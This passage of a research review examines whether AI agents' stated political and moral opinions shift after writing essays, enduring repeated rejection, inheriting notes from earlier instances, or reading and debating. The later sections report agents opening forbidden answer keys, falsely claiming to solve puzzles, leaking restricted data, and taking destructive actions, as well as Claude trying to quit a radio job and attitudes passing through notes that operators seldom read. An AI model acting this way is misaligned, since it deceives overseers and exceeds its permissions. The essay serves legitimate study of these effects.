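A choice effect alone would show that a model takes account of the circumstances in which someone wrote a text. Lehr and colleagues go further, arguing that if an agent's freedom to choose affects the shift, the model must contain an agent of some kind, at least as a point of reference, and so has developed something that functions like a human sense of self. But Bem's observers also took account of how much money Bob had accepted, even though they were judging a stranger. A reader needs only an idea of how people's words relate to their opinions to be sensitive to choice.

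The choice effect also doesn't distinguish dissonance from self-perception, since both theories predict it. The title of the January 2025 preprint used "cognitive consistency", a term that covers both. When Lehr and colleagues published the work in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later that year, the title used "cognitive dissonance". The abstract makes the same claims in both versions, and none of them favours Festinger's theory over Bem's.

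Varying both choice and authorship in one experiment would be more informative than varying either alone. Choice widened the gap between positive and negative essays by 0.56 when GPT-4o wrote them. An experimenter could show the model the same essays but attribute them to another writer, who had either chosen a side or been assigned one. If choice again widened the gap by about 0.56, the model would be giving more weight to any freely expressed view, whoever expressed it. If choice no longer widened the gap, the effect would depend on the model appearing as the author. That would be much better evidence for something like a self, although inference about the Assistant's persona could also explain the result.

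### Three theories written as instructions

Matyas and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote three theories out as reasoning steps and checked whether simulated people who followed those steps behaved like the participants in the classic experiments. They did not test whether a model itself tends towards dissonance. As in a tabletop role-playing game, a game master program describes each scene and decides what happens, while a language model describes what each character does. Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, generated all the text.

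Each theory became a list of questions that the model answered about its character before acting:

- **Festinger.** What are the character's attitudes and beliefs in this situation, do they conflict with each other or with what the character is doing, and how could the character resolve an important conflict?
- **Aronson.** The same questions, but only conflicts that threaten the character's view of themselves as moral or competent count. This is Elliot Aronson's self-consistency theory, from the 1960s.
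- **Bem.** What kind of person am I, what kind of situation is this, and what would a person like me do in it?

A fourth, plain actor went through the same scenes without any of these questions.

In one run of the boring-task experiment, a character named Priya has spent half an hour turning pegs and has agreed to tell the next participant, for $5, that it was fun. The Festinger steps detect the conflict between her boredom and her promise, generate three ways to resolve it, and pick the thought that $5 is a reasonable amount for a quick favour. The software then stores that thought in Priya's memory, where it can influence her later answers. The prompt for the last Festinger step includes the statement that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of undoing it, so part of the theory's prediction is already in the instructions.

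Matyas and colleagues raised the payments to $5 and $200 to allow for inflation. They also simulated a 1975 experiment by Comer and Laird, in which people learned that they would have to eat a dead earthworm, waited ten minutes, and then heard that they could measure the worm instead. Most ate it anyway. They had apparently accepted the idea while they waited, for example by deciding that they were brave or that they deserved it. The comparison group knew from the start that they could choose. Matyas and colleagues ran 50 simulations in each condition.

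| | Original study | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | Plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment after small payment (−5 to +5) | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment after large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Enjoyment, control group | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ate the worm after expecting to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm, free to choose throughout | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

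All three theories reproduced the main patterns. Characters enjoyed the boring task more after the small payment than after the large one. The difference was clear for Festinger's and Bem's theories but only 0.38 points for Aronson's, about two and a half times its standard error. The theories also reproduced a third experiment, in which people rated a product more highly after choosing it over one they liked about as much. The chosen product's rating rose by 1.18 to 1.55 points on an 8-point scale, compared with 0.20 for the plain model.

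The plain model never ate the worm, and its characters did not enjoy the boring task more when they were paid less. But in both paid conditions, they rated the task 0.75 to 0.93 points higher than in the control condition, a difference several times its standard error. These ratings seem to contradict Matyas and colleagues' conclusion that the model showed no attitude change in any condition. The paid characters had agreed to call the task enjoyable, whereas the control characters had only agreed to describe it. The money may have put the paid characters in a better mood, but they may also have shifted towards what they had said, regardless of the amount. The second possibility would match the 39-laboratory replication.

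### Making a dull task dull

Matyas and colleagues kept adjusting the scenes and reasoning steps until the three theories reproduced the published findings, so the match with the original studies is not independent evidence for any of the theories. The adjustments they had to make are more informative than the match.

In early versions, the characters often didn't find the task boring. They treated peg-turning as meditation or as an exercise in concentration, and a character who finds a task meaningful has no lie to justify. To prevent this, the researchers had the experimenter explain that the task was not a test of skill or focus, changed the prompt to ask only for simple actions with the pegs, and gave each character a memory of finding the work tedious. Characters also didn't reliably see $5 as little or $200 as a lot, so the final version repeatedly told them how to view the money. Many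 were happy to help simply because the experimenter seemed stressed.

Some characters objected to eating the worm on animal welfare or research ethics grounds, while others looked forward to it as an adventure. Part of the problem was that every character started the day in a library, which seems to have made them think like academics. When asked to rate consumer products, characters criticised capitalism and worried about surveillance until the experimenter explained that "desirability" meant how useful a product would be to them. They also became suspicious when told that the ratings were for manufacturers, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding the experimenter trustworthy. Matyas and colleagues argue that the original experiments depended on 1950s assumptions, such as trust in authority and acceptance of dull work, that are not part of the theories.

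The tuning also makes the comparison with the plain model less fair. All the actors went through the same final scenes, but the researchers had adjusted those scenes to suit the three theories. Similar adjustments for the plain model might have produced some of the missing effects.

Still, the simulations show that explicit reasoning steps can produce the classic patterns in a model that doesn't otherwise show them. Many current agents write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent compared what it was doing with what it believes in those notes, it could go through something like the Festinger steps without anyone having programmed them. Since three different sets of steps led to much the same behaviour, we couldn't tell which set an agent had followed just from seeing the classic pattern in its answers.

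### Why would a model show an effect that people do not?

Students in the 39-laboratory replication shifted their attitudes by the same amount whether or not they had a choice. On that evidence, GPT-4o was like people in shifting under orders, but unlike them in shifting further when it had a choice. Lehr and colleagues treat its large shift under orders as the odd result, because older studies found little or no attitude change in people who had no choice. Their preprint cites Pauer and colleagues' reanalysis of the replication data as support for the importance of choice, but not the replication itself.

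One explanation is that GPT-4o learned the result from psychology textbooks. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested this possibility on a different effect, conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people answered an easy question about the length of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. Three models almost never conformed in this test when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt did name it, gpt-oss-120B gave the wrong answer in 97% of the key trials, and in 86% when the researchers changed the subject matter. The other two, both Llama models, still hardly ever conformed.

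A model can therefore reproduce a textbook result when prompted to, but a set-up that only resembles the experiment may not be enough to prompt it. Lehr and colleagues closely followed the standard wording for human participants but did not name dissonance theory. If GPT-4o had been reproducing the standard account, it should have shifted little under orders, but it showed three quarters of the full effect. Simple recall is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though it could account for the extra shift when GPT-4o was given a choice.

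Prompt wording is a stronger candidate. Lehr and colleagues ran 12 pilots before the main studies. Positive and negative essays led to different ratings in all of them, but the effect of choice appeared in only some. It was clear for Putin's leadership, though only after negative essays. It was uncertain for his leadership style, and a small pilot on the Chinese leader Xi Jinping found no clear effect. The researchers then added a question asking GPT-4o to confirm that it had, or had not, freely chosen its side. A choice effect appeared in four of the next five pilots, but the question also added another statement about free choice to the context.

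The last pilot compared two prompts that gave GPT-4o no choice about which essay to write. One ordered it to write a particular essay, and the other said that a random process had assigned the essay. The gap between positive and negative essays was 1.25 after an order, 1.64 after random assignment and 2.15 after a choice. Replacing the order with random assignment therefore removed about two fifths of the difference between an order and a choice. With only about 20 conversations per condition, this could be due to chance, but it suggests that some of the choice effect in the main study came from the forcefulness of "I insist".

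When asked in the same pilot, GPT-4o often answered that it had not had a choice, even in the choice condition. Lehr and colleagues concede that this was partly correct, since the prompt had steered it towards one side. The choice effect appeared anyway, so it doesn't seem to depend on the model reporting that it had a choice.

The researchers in the main study fixed the prompts before collecting 900 conversations, and the effect was far too large to be chance. However, the wording of those prompts limits how far the result is likely to extend to other prompts, let alone to an agent whose instructions never mention freedom.

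The best explanation is that GPT-4o learned how people interpret each other's words. Most writing about human behaviour assumes that a statement someone chose to make reveals more about their views than one they were ordered to make. This is a reasonable inference for an observer, although Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) presents the choice effect as a humanlike irrationality. If GPT-4o treats the conversation as evidence about the Assistant, a freely chosen essay in praise of Putin should raise the Assistant's rating of him more than an assigned one. Students who wrote about tuition fees did not seem to reason this way about themselves. They already knew what they thought of higher fees, so they could learn little from how freely they had written.

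On this view, a model trained on human writing may behave the way people expect others to behave rather than the way people actually behave. Researchers could test this by running the tuition-fee experiment on a model and also asking it to predict the results for human students. If the model's own ratings were closer to its predictions than to the students' real ratings, it would be behaving like Bem's observers.

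It is also unclear whether the effect survives in newer models, because nobody appears to have repeated the choice experiment on the models that agents run on in 2026. Results varied even within GPT-4o in 2024. Lehr and colleagues noticed that different ChatGPT accounts gave consistently different ratings on the same day, and they suspected that an unannounced update had weakened the choice effect between their second and third pilots. In the main studies, they therefore ran every condition in the same account on the same day. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) covers more models, including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, but uses "dissonance" in a different sense. It gave the models contradictory prompts and looked for hedging, excessive justification and sudden changes of position, so it doesn't show whether writing an essay would change their attitudes.

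## Does repetitive, thankless work change the political views agents express?

In February 2026, Imas, Hall and Nguyen reported that having its technical summaries sent back changed what a model said about how society should be run. This is more surprising than an essay praising Putin affecting a model's later answers about him, because the summaries weren't about politics. The three researchers published the experiment as a blog post, and no full paper or direct replication appears to have followed. The evidence on political views therefore comes from one study, though other researchers have measured how rejection and bad management affect agents in other ways.

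### Worker C's conditions

Imas and colleagues ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, including three runs of Sonnet, and varied four conditions. In each session, they told the model that it was Worker C on a four-person team that processed text. Its job was to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric.

| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with clear, specific feedback, or five to six rounds of unexplained rejection |
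| Pay | Equal, unequal by performance, unequal by coin flip, or more for a human-operated system |
| Manager | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

The rejected summaries were adequate. The manager sent them back, saying only that the work "still isn't fully meeting the rubric". Worker C learned how the team's credits had been divided only after finishing the task. The experiment covered all 32 combinations of these conditions, with an average of 115 sessions each, and the prompts contained no political ideology.

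Each model then rated its agreement with political statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe their AI models. The models also wrote tweets and op-eds based on their experience.

### A small shift, widest in Sonnet

Models whose work was repeatedly sent back expressed less faith in the system. The shift was roughly 2% to 5% of the scale, or 0.1 to 0.3 points. A 0.3-point drop would result if answers were one point lower in three out of ten sessions and unchanged in the rest. By comparison, the students who argued for higher tuition fees ended up about 6% of their scale above those who wrote about something else.

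Cohen's *d* was largest in Sonnet, at −0.6, although the narrow spread of a model's answers tends to inflate this figure. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance. If the sessions were spread evenly over the five runs, a single run of Sonnet had 368 sessions with rejection and 368 without, so the standard error of *d* would be about 0.08.

Among the questions on legitimacy, the largest effect was on the statement "Society needs radical restructuring". Worker C had dealt with only one manager and one rubric, so the statement is much broader than its complaint. Sonnet also expressed more support for redistribution and unions, more criticism of inequality, and more agreement that AI companies should treat their models fairly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not shift on these topics.

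Sonnet started as the least progressive of the three models, so the other two may have had less room to move. Sonnet's training may also make it more likely to connect a bad job with politics. Testing statements on which all three models start near the middle of the scale would help separate these explanations.

Pay and treatment did not change the agents' answers much. This surprised Imas and colleagues, given how much people discuss agents' responses to good or bad treatment.

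### Would people have reacted this way?

This pattern only partly matches the theories of fairness at work. As the theories predict, unexplained rejection made the system seem less legitimate. They also predict a reaction to the unfair coin flip and the curt manager, but these had little effect. The clearest shift was in views about society as a whole, whereas the theories mostly concern views about the manager and the employer.

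Dissonance and self-perception do worse, since both predict a better opinion of the job and the models' answers moved the other way.

The comparison between conditions is not quite fair because they took up different amounts of the history. A model in the rejection condition received five or six refusals and wrote a new draft after most of them, while its pay appeared in a single announcement at the end. The credits also bought nothing, so losing a coin flip changed only a number in Worker C's prompt, whereas it would leave an employee with less money for rent.

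A model's response to money may also depend on the professional norms of its assigned role. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models played a senior associate reviewing a fictional client's accounts. An offer of career advancement made them less willing to revise their estimates, and they described it as a threat to their independence. Auditors are supposed to distrust such offers. Summarisers have no similar norm for judging an unfair credit split, so models in that role may have had little to guide their response.

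The weak effects of pay, manner and threats are also hard to reconcile with the simple version of persona inference, in which repeated events soon stop adding evidence. If that version were right, a sixth identical rejection should matter less than a first threat of replacement. It didn't, possibly because each rejection also led the model to write more text of its own.

### Was it the rejection or the length?

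Compared with quick acceptance, repeated rejection made the history longer, added drafts to it, came without useful feedback and gave Worker C a reason to complain. Hall said in an interview with Gilson (2026), *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, that the comparison group also received more praise. Some of the gap could therefore come from praise making answers more contented, rather than rejection making them more resentful. A better comparison would use a manager who asks for five or six revisions and explains each one, or one who accepts every summary and assigns another.

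Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Gemma Needs Help*, but measured distress instead of political views. They gave models tasks such as an unsolvable arithmetic puzzle and rejected every answer. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for openly frustrated or distressed language. Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. When the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answers, the scores stayed at about 1.7. So neither the number of turns nor being stuck on an impossible puzzle explains the rise.

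Seeing its own earlier replies contributed heavily to the negative emotion Gemma expressed. When Soligo and colleagues replaced those replies with a notice that they had been omitted, about 14% of Gemma's responses to the puzzles showed strong negative emotion by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when the replies were visible. The rejections alone had some effect, but a much smaller one.

The distress could reflect self-perception, with the model inferring from its apologies that it is upset, or it could be a plain context effect. It was about as strong when the whole exchange appeared inside one user message. But that message introduced the replies with "Previously you responded", so they still appeared to be the model's own.

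Distress doesn't seem to have caused Sonnet's political shift. Soligo and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two of the three models that played Worker C, and found strong negative emotion in fewer than 1% of their eight-turn conversations. Yet Sonnet showed the largest political shift. The tasks were different, and the scoring counted only explicit emotional language, so it may have missed some of Sonnet's reactions. Still, a company can't assume an agent's views are stable because it sounds calm.

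How a model reacts to rejection also depends heavily on its training. Gemma and two other open models, Qwen and OLMo, were about equally prone to distress before the training that turned them into assistants, which increased the tendency in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma to prefer calm replies to frustrated ones, using just 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles. The share of replies with strong negative emotion fell from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests, including ones without puzzles. If political reactions depend on training as much, a finding about Sonnet 4.5 may not hold for the next Claude model, let alone for agents in general.

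### Did the survey invite the answer?

Worker C went straight from a run of arbitrary rejections to questions about unions and inequality. One reader of the post pointed out that this "smells" like an experiment, and that a model that notices may express more or less Marxist sentiment than it otherwise would. Imas and colleagues found clear signs in some of the writing that the models knew they were being studied, and accept that this may limit how far the results apply to real work. The tweets and op-eds are also weaker evidence because, although "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words most characteristic of models whose work had been rejected, the instructions had asked them to write about that experience.

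Unexplained rejection may itself look like a test. In experiments by Soligo and colleagues, a user asked about a "De Monsa rule" and kept telling the model its answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that the rule might not exist and that "you're testing whether I'll eventually fabricate an answer".

But if the models were only giving the results they thought the experimenters wanted, the other conditions should have shifted their answers too. Paying one worker less because of a coin flip is a clear cue before a question on inequality, yet it made little difference. The cue may have been too brief to matter. Experimenters could apply Orne's check by asking a fresh copy of each model to predict Worker C's answers. If the copy predicts that unequal pay will have a strong effect, guessing the hypothesis becomes a poor explanation of the actual answers. Experimenters could also check whether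 the shift remains when they exclude sessions in which the model mentions being tested.

One case that did not involve a survey comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses. It put several models in charge of radio stations. Android Authority reported that Claude's broadcasts increasingly focused on labour unions, burnout and work-life balance. Claude then questioned whether it was ethical to make it broadcast nonstop and tried to quit. Andon Labs responded by automatically sending it encouraging messages. The station run by GPT barely mentioned politics in several months.

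This fits with Sonnet being the model whose views moved on the most topics, but it's an anecdote. There was no second Claude station on a lighter schedule to compare it with, so we can't tell whether the workload was responsible. The political talk could also have come from the news, since Gizmodo reports that Claude's station discussed a shooting in Minneapolis and the political conflict around it.

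### Notes for the next worker

Imas and colleagues ran a follow-up of 320 sessions to test whether notes could carry the shift into later sessions. They asked agents that had worked under the conditions above to write a note of two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves. New agents then received these notes and did the light version of the job. Those with notes from agents whose work had been rejected expressed more radical views on average, even though the manager had quickly accepted their own work.

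The notes rarely mentioned politics, but almost all described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro warned its successor about systems that enforce rules arbitrarily and told it to "remember the feeling of having no voice". It advised the successor to look for ways to appeal or discuss decisions and, if there were none, to guard against frustration and do the task as given.

The follow-up partly resolves the objection about length. The later agents had short, easy jobs and inherited notes of about the same requested length, so a long history of their own cannot explain their answers. They inherited a description of bad treatment, but it is unclear whether it mattered that an earlier version of themselves wrote it. A note by another model, or a newspaper article about an arbitrary boss, might have had the same effect.

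The wording of the request probably encouraged this kind of note. The agent was asked for the most important things it had "noticed, learned, or realized", and told that the future instance would be working in a different setting. Tips on the rubric would be of little use there, so the experience itself was the obvious subject. A coding agent is more likely to note which test command works. The experiment shows that attitudes can pass through such notes, but gives little idea of how often they do in ordinary use.

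It also covers only one handover. The effect might fade over a few sessions if an agent that inherits a bitter note then gets easier work and writes a more positive one. If each agent copied the old warnings forward, the effect could last indefinitely.

Imas and colleagues regard such notes as a problem for oversight because operators seldom read what agents write for other agents. Searching the notes for political statements would turn up almost nothing, and a filter strict enough to remove every remark about working conditions might also remove useful advice, such as a warning that a certain reviewer rejects work without giving reasons.

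### Does it matter if it is only a persona?

Imas and colleagues interpret the shift as a change of persona and don't claim that the models came to believe anything. Hall told Gilson that this was one of the hypotheses behind the experiment. Models learn from many Reddit posts complaining about late-stage capitalism, and a grinding task might lead an agent to draw on them.

They argue that the shift still matters. Companies may let agents decide insurance claims, shortlist job applicants, draft budgets or arbitrate disputes, and a persona's values could influence those decisions whether or not the agent holds them with conviction. An agent that expresses doubts about the system might also put in less effort or sabotage its work. In their view, a company that runs thousands of agents under different conditions is running thousands of experiments on the agents' values without checking the results.

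The argument is strongest where many copies of one model do the same job. Copies with similar histories would all shift in the same direction, whereas human claims assessors have bad weeks at different times, so their moods partly cancel out. If, hypothetically, grinding work raised the approval rate for borderline claims from 50% to 52%, there would be 2,000 more approvals in every 100,000 such claims. But the experiment did not measure any agent's later decisions, so it gives no evidence of even a change that small. Hall says this is still to be done, for instance by checking whether an agent summarises the news differently after its stated views have changed.

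### Actions after rejection

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, measured later actions but did not ask about politics. They gave Gemma 3 27B up to seven rejections or the same number of neutral replies, then an opportunity to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, the model could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false statement or quit. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies.

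Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which rose by 38 percentage points. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches" and would now read the file. This may reflect frustration, but a model told seven times that its reasoning is wrong also has a practical reason to look up the answer. On an arithmetic task, Gemma was no worse at correcting errors after rejection, which suggests a response to a particular obstacle more than a general decline in conduct.

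Signs of frustration and desperation in Gemma's internal activations predicted which conversations would end in misbehaviour, but the frustration another model detected in Gemma's replies did not. If these internal states caused the misbehaviour, artificially strengthening them should increase it. When Jhaveri and colleagues strengthened desperation, the rate of misbehaviour instead fell slightly, by about as much as it did after a random change of the same size. The changes were small, so this is only weak evidence against a causal role.

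They also found that the frustration in Gemma's replies fell to nearly zero after a single neutral turn, but its scores on a questionnaire about negative feelings stayed elevated. Nobody has checked whether a single neutral turn would also undo Worker C's change of opinion.

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, ran six models through 210 office tasks under 16 combinations of supervisor, peer and memory conditions. A run counted as unsafe if the agent leaked restricted information, took a destructive action or did the work badly. When all conditions were neutral, 26.7% of runs were unsafe. Replacing a supportive supervisor with a hostile one raised the unsafe rate by 42.7 percentage points.

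That doesn't necessarily contradict the weak effect of the curt manager on Worker C. Worker C's manager was only unpleasant, while the hostile supervisor in *Workerville* pressed for immediate progress and asked the agent to skip approvals or disclose restricted material, so much of the increase could be obedience. The two experiments also measured different outcomes.

The memory condition is closer to the notes that Worker C left. Luo and colleagues gave some agents memories that expressed resentment and suspicion towards the people they worked for, or that recorded times they had acted first and asked later. These memories raised the unsafe rate by 33.5 points compared with memories that encouraged caution. The increase can't all be attributed to resentment, because the precedents for acting first amount to bad advice.

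When Luo and colleagues added a supportive supervisor and careful coworkers to the bad memories, the unsafe rate rose by another 14.5 points, and it rose for every outcome they measured. Such support would normally be expected to calm a resentful employee. The researchers conclude that agents can behave like badly treated workers without the same underlying mechanism, and they leave the cause of this result open. The result is also hard to explain as the model playing an embittered worker, because that character should soften too.

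## Do reading, research and debate move a model's opinions?

Many agents read policy reports, search the web or argue with other agents. Unlike Worker C's summaries, which had nothing to do with politics, this work can bear directly on questions the agents are later asked. In November 2025, Geng and colleagues tested whether such work changes a model's answers. They asked a question, gave the model a task that filled its context with text, and asked again. The answers often changed, but some would have changed without the task, and the study's design makes it hard to tell how many.

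### Four tasks

The debate and persuasion tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 "safety queries", which are requests that one model would answer and another would refuse. In a debate, two models from different developers defended opposing answers. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to convince the other with an assigned technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy.

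In the reading task, a model summarised up to 80,000 words of a political text. Seven of the texts were conservative, such as Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and seven were progressive, such as Karl Marx's *Capital*. In the research task, the model received only a text's title and searched the web for material. Before and after each task, it chose whether to support or oppose each of 51 policies, such as stricter gun laws. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

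| | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |

Research may have changed fewer answers because much less of the original text reaches the model's context. Research agents tend to save short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons.

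Geng and colleagues also measured actions. In one tool-use task, an agent at a border checkpoint could inspect applications and had to approve or deny each one. It denied an applicant whose documents were missing, and the judging model, GPT-5-mini, counted the denial as support for stricter immigration controls. Someone who favours open borders might do the same if the job required documents, so the measure picks up rule-following as well as political opinion.

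### How many answers would have changed anyway?

Geng and colleagues tested whether the share of changed answers was greater than zero, but they don't report a control in which a model answered the same questions twice with no task in between. The share can't be negative, so any randomness in the answers pushes it above zero, and the test could find a significant "shift" in a model that had read nothing. The tests therefore can't show that the shifts are "not noise but systematic", though Geng cites them as evidence of this in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026).

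Other studies give some idea of the noise. In a pilot reported in *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked models for yes-or-no judgments about code, online comments and meals, repeating each question ten times in a clean context. On average, 95.9% of the answers matched the majority for that question, so two runs would disagree at most about 8% of the time. Political answers can be less stable when the prompt changes. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues with several prompting strategies. The model's stance stayed the same across all the strategies in only 118 of the 216 pairs of model and issue.

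A change to the model can also be mistaken for an effect of the task. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared chatbots' ratings of the same items on different days. For most chatbots, ratings made 25 days apart differed only slightly more than ratings made one day apart. For Mistral, the difference grew from 0.67 points to about 1.0, mostly because of a single change to its system.

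The research task offers a rough check on the noise in Geng and colleagues' own questions. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so random variation is unlikely to explain most of its change after reading. The size of that change is less certain. The headline figure is 13.5%, but the average across the 14 texts is 10.4%, and the figure from the significance test, which covered 39 questions per text, is 5.3%.

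The same check gives weaker evidence that reading changed the models' actions. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini changed their actions almost as often after research as after reading, which suggests that many of those actions would have varied anyway. Grok is an exception. On average, 48% of its actions changed after it read a conservative text, compared with 21% after it researched one.

Another problem with the debate figures is that Geng and colleagues chose questions on which the two models had disagreed. If two models each answer "yes" to a question in 80% of runs, they will disagree 32% of the time. If the experimenter selects the question after one of those disagreements and asks it again, the model that said "no" has an 80% chance of switching and the other has a 20% chance, so on average half the answers would change without any debate. Answers to most of the dilemmas may have been more stable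 than this, but repeating the questions before the debate would have shown how often answers changed without it.

### Changes in both directions

The percentages in the table include changes in either direction, so they don't show how far a model moved politically. After reading conservative texts, GPT-5 changed about 15% of its answers, but the share of conservative answers rose by only 7.2 points, from 21.6%. About 11% of its answers must have moved right and 4% left. Claude changed about 27% of its answers after the same texts, but its net move to the right was only 4.5 points, so about 16% must have moved right and 11% or 12% left. Many of Claude's changes went against the text it had just read, as one would expect from random variation.

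Geng and colleagues asked models to rate their agreement with statements from 0 to 100. After Grok read Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, its answers moved by an average of 54.7 points. Conservative texts generally changed more answers than progressive ones, probably because all the models began with mostly progressive answers and had more room to move right.

It's still unclear whether Grok was giving its own opinion or Kirk's. Under the reading prompt, it had to summarise passages that "fully capture the spirit of the document", and it may have answered the survey in that spirit too. A person who had just been asked to explain Kirk's outlook might do the same if it wasn't clear from the next question that the exercise was over.

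### Do longer texts have more effect?

To test the effect of length, Geng and colleagues cut two conservative and two progressive texts to 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens (a token averages about three quarters of an English word). Longer excerpts from the conservative texts generally changed more answers, while with the progressive texts the change either appeared early or did not appear at all. The researchers picked four texts that had already produced noticeable changes, so the results may not hold for others.

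They also varied the length of the persuasion task from two to ten rounds. GPT-5 and Claude changed most of their stated positions early, but their actions kept changing as the conversation continued. An agent's actions could therefore change between rounds four and ten while its stated opinion stayed the same. The growth in action changes is better evidence of a real effect than the totals are, because random variation alone would not be expected to increase with each round. However, length itself may have an effect, because a model's default persona can weaken over a long conversation.

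### Removing the relevant sentences

Geng and colleagues tested whether a book that changes a model's answer on taxation does so through its passages on taxation. They used Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, with six texts and ten of the policy questions. They converted every sentence and policy topic into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then found the sentences most relevant to each topic using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. They replaced the top 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences with a placeholder and repeated the reading task.

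Removing sentences did not reliably reduce the shift. Grok changed 90% of its answers to these questions both with the complete conservative texts and with the top 200 sentences removed. With the progressive texts, it changed 70% of its answers when the texts were complete, 83% with 100 sentences removed, and 53% with 200 removed. DeepSeek's results were just as irregular. Each percentage is probably based on about 30 answers, so one answer accounts for more than three percentage points.

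Geng and colleagues conclude that the shift comes from a text's broad framing, not from specific information about a topic. Persona inference would explain this well, since a conservative character would have opinions on subjects the book never mentions.

But the similarity measure may have missed many relevant arguments. A passage on the dangers of central planning applies to rent control even if it doesn't mention housing, and its wording may differ greatly from "support implementing rent control policies". The masks were also small. An 80,000-word book with 20 words per sentence has about 4,000 sentences, so removing 200 leaves 95% of them, and political books tend to repeat their main arguments.

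Another part of the experiment, however, suggests that Grok did not need the broad framing of a complete book. When it read only the 50 most relevant sentences, it changed as many answers as it did after the complete texts, 90% for the conservative texts and 70% for the progressive ones. But 50 sentences from Kirk may still convey a good deal of his outlook. A clearer test would use conservative authors' writing on subjects unrelated to politics. If an essay on gardening by Roger Scruton shifted a model's answer on taxation, topic-specific arguments would be very unlikely to be the cause.

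### Is a changed refusal a changed belief?

Half of the questions in the debate task were safety queries. One was a request for a guide to giving presents to public officials under an invented law that permits it. A model may first treat this as harmless fiction, then decide to refuse after its opponent points out that the guide would work just as well for bribery. The model has then learned something about the request, or at least accepted a different description of it, without changing its view of bribery.

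Geng and colleagues say that Claude's safety training often led it to refuse safety queries, which made it more likely to persuade its opponent, GPT-5, that they were harmful. GPT-5 changed more than twice as many answers as Claude, which suggests that this happened often. The published percentages combine safety queries with moral dilemmas, so a shift of about 55% could mean that GPT-5 changed its answer to 90% of the queries and only 20% of the dilemmas. Any change in what an agent is willing to do matters to an operator, but only a change on the dilemmas would be good evidence that the agent's values had changed.

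### Persuasion or the model's own words?

None of the four tasks shows whether a model was responding to other people's arguments or to its own. In a debate, a model reads its opponent's case and writes its own. If self-perception affects the model, writing its own case should strengthen its original position, so when it moves towards its opponent, the opponent's arguments are the more likely cause. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) likewise found that supplying counterarguments could reverse a model's political stance even when its first answer was strong. But once a model concedes a point, the concession stays in its context for every later round, and may influence its final answer more than the argument that prompted it.

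In the reading task, the model summarizes a conservative book, so it also writes a short conservative text, much like GPT-4o's essay about Putin. Running the task without the summary would show how much of any change in the model's opinions comes from writing.

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) includes the kind of control missing from the earlier debates. Ten agents, all running on the same model, discussed electric vehicle subsidies for 20 rounds and answered the same six questions after each round. In the control, agents answered the questions 20 times and could see their own earlier answers, but they wrote no statements and saw none from other agents.

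On a scale from −1 to 1, the agents' opinions began with a standard deviation of 0.47. When Claude Opus 5 ran the agents, this fell to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 in the control, which had no discussion. With GPT-4.1, it fell to 0.34 with discussion but rose to 0.60 without it. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have suggested that discussion made Claude's agents converge, though they also converged without it, and would have underestimated the effect of discussion on GPT-4.1's agents. *From Drift to Coherence* also found that answers can drift when a model simply answers the same question repeatedly.

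Discussion mattered more when the agents had firmly assigned opinions. All of Claude Opus 5's agents then stayed on their own side in the control, but 40% switched sides after discussion. This comparison doesn't isolate persuasion by others, because the control removed the agents' own statements as well as everyone else's.

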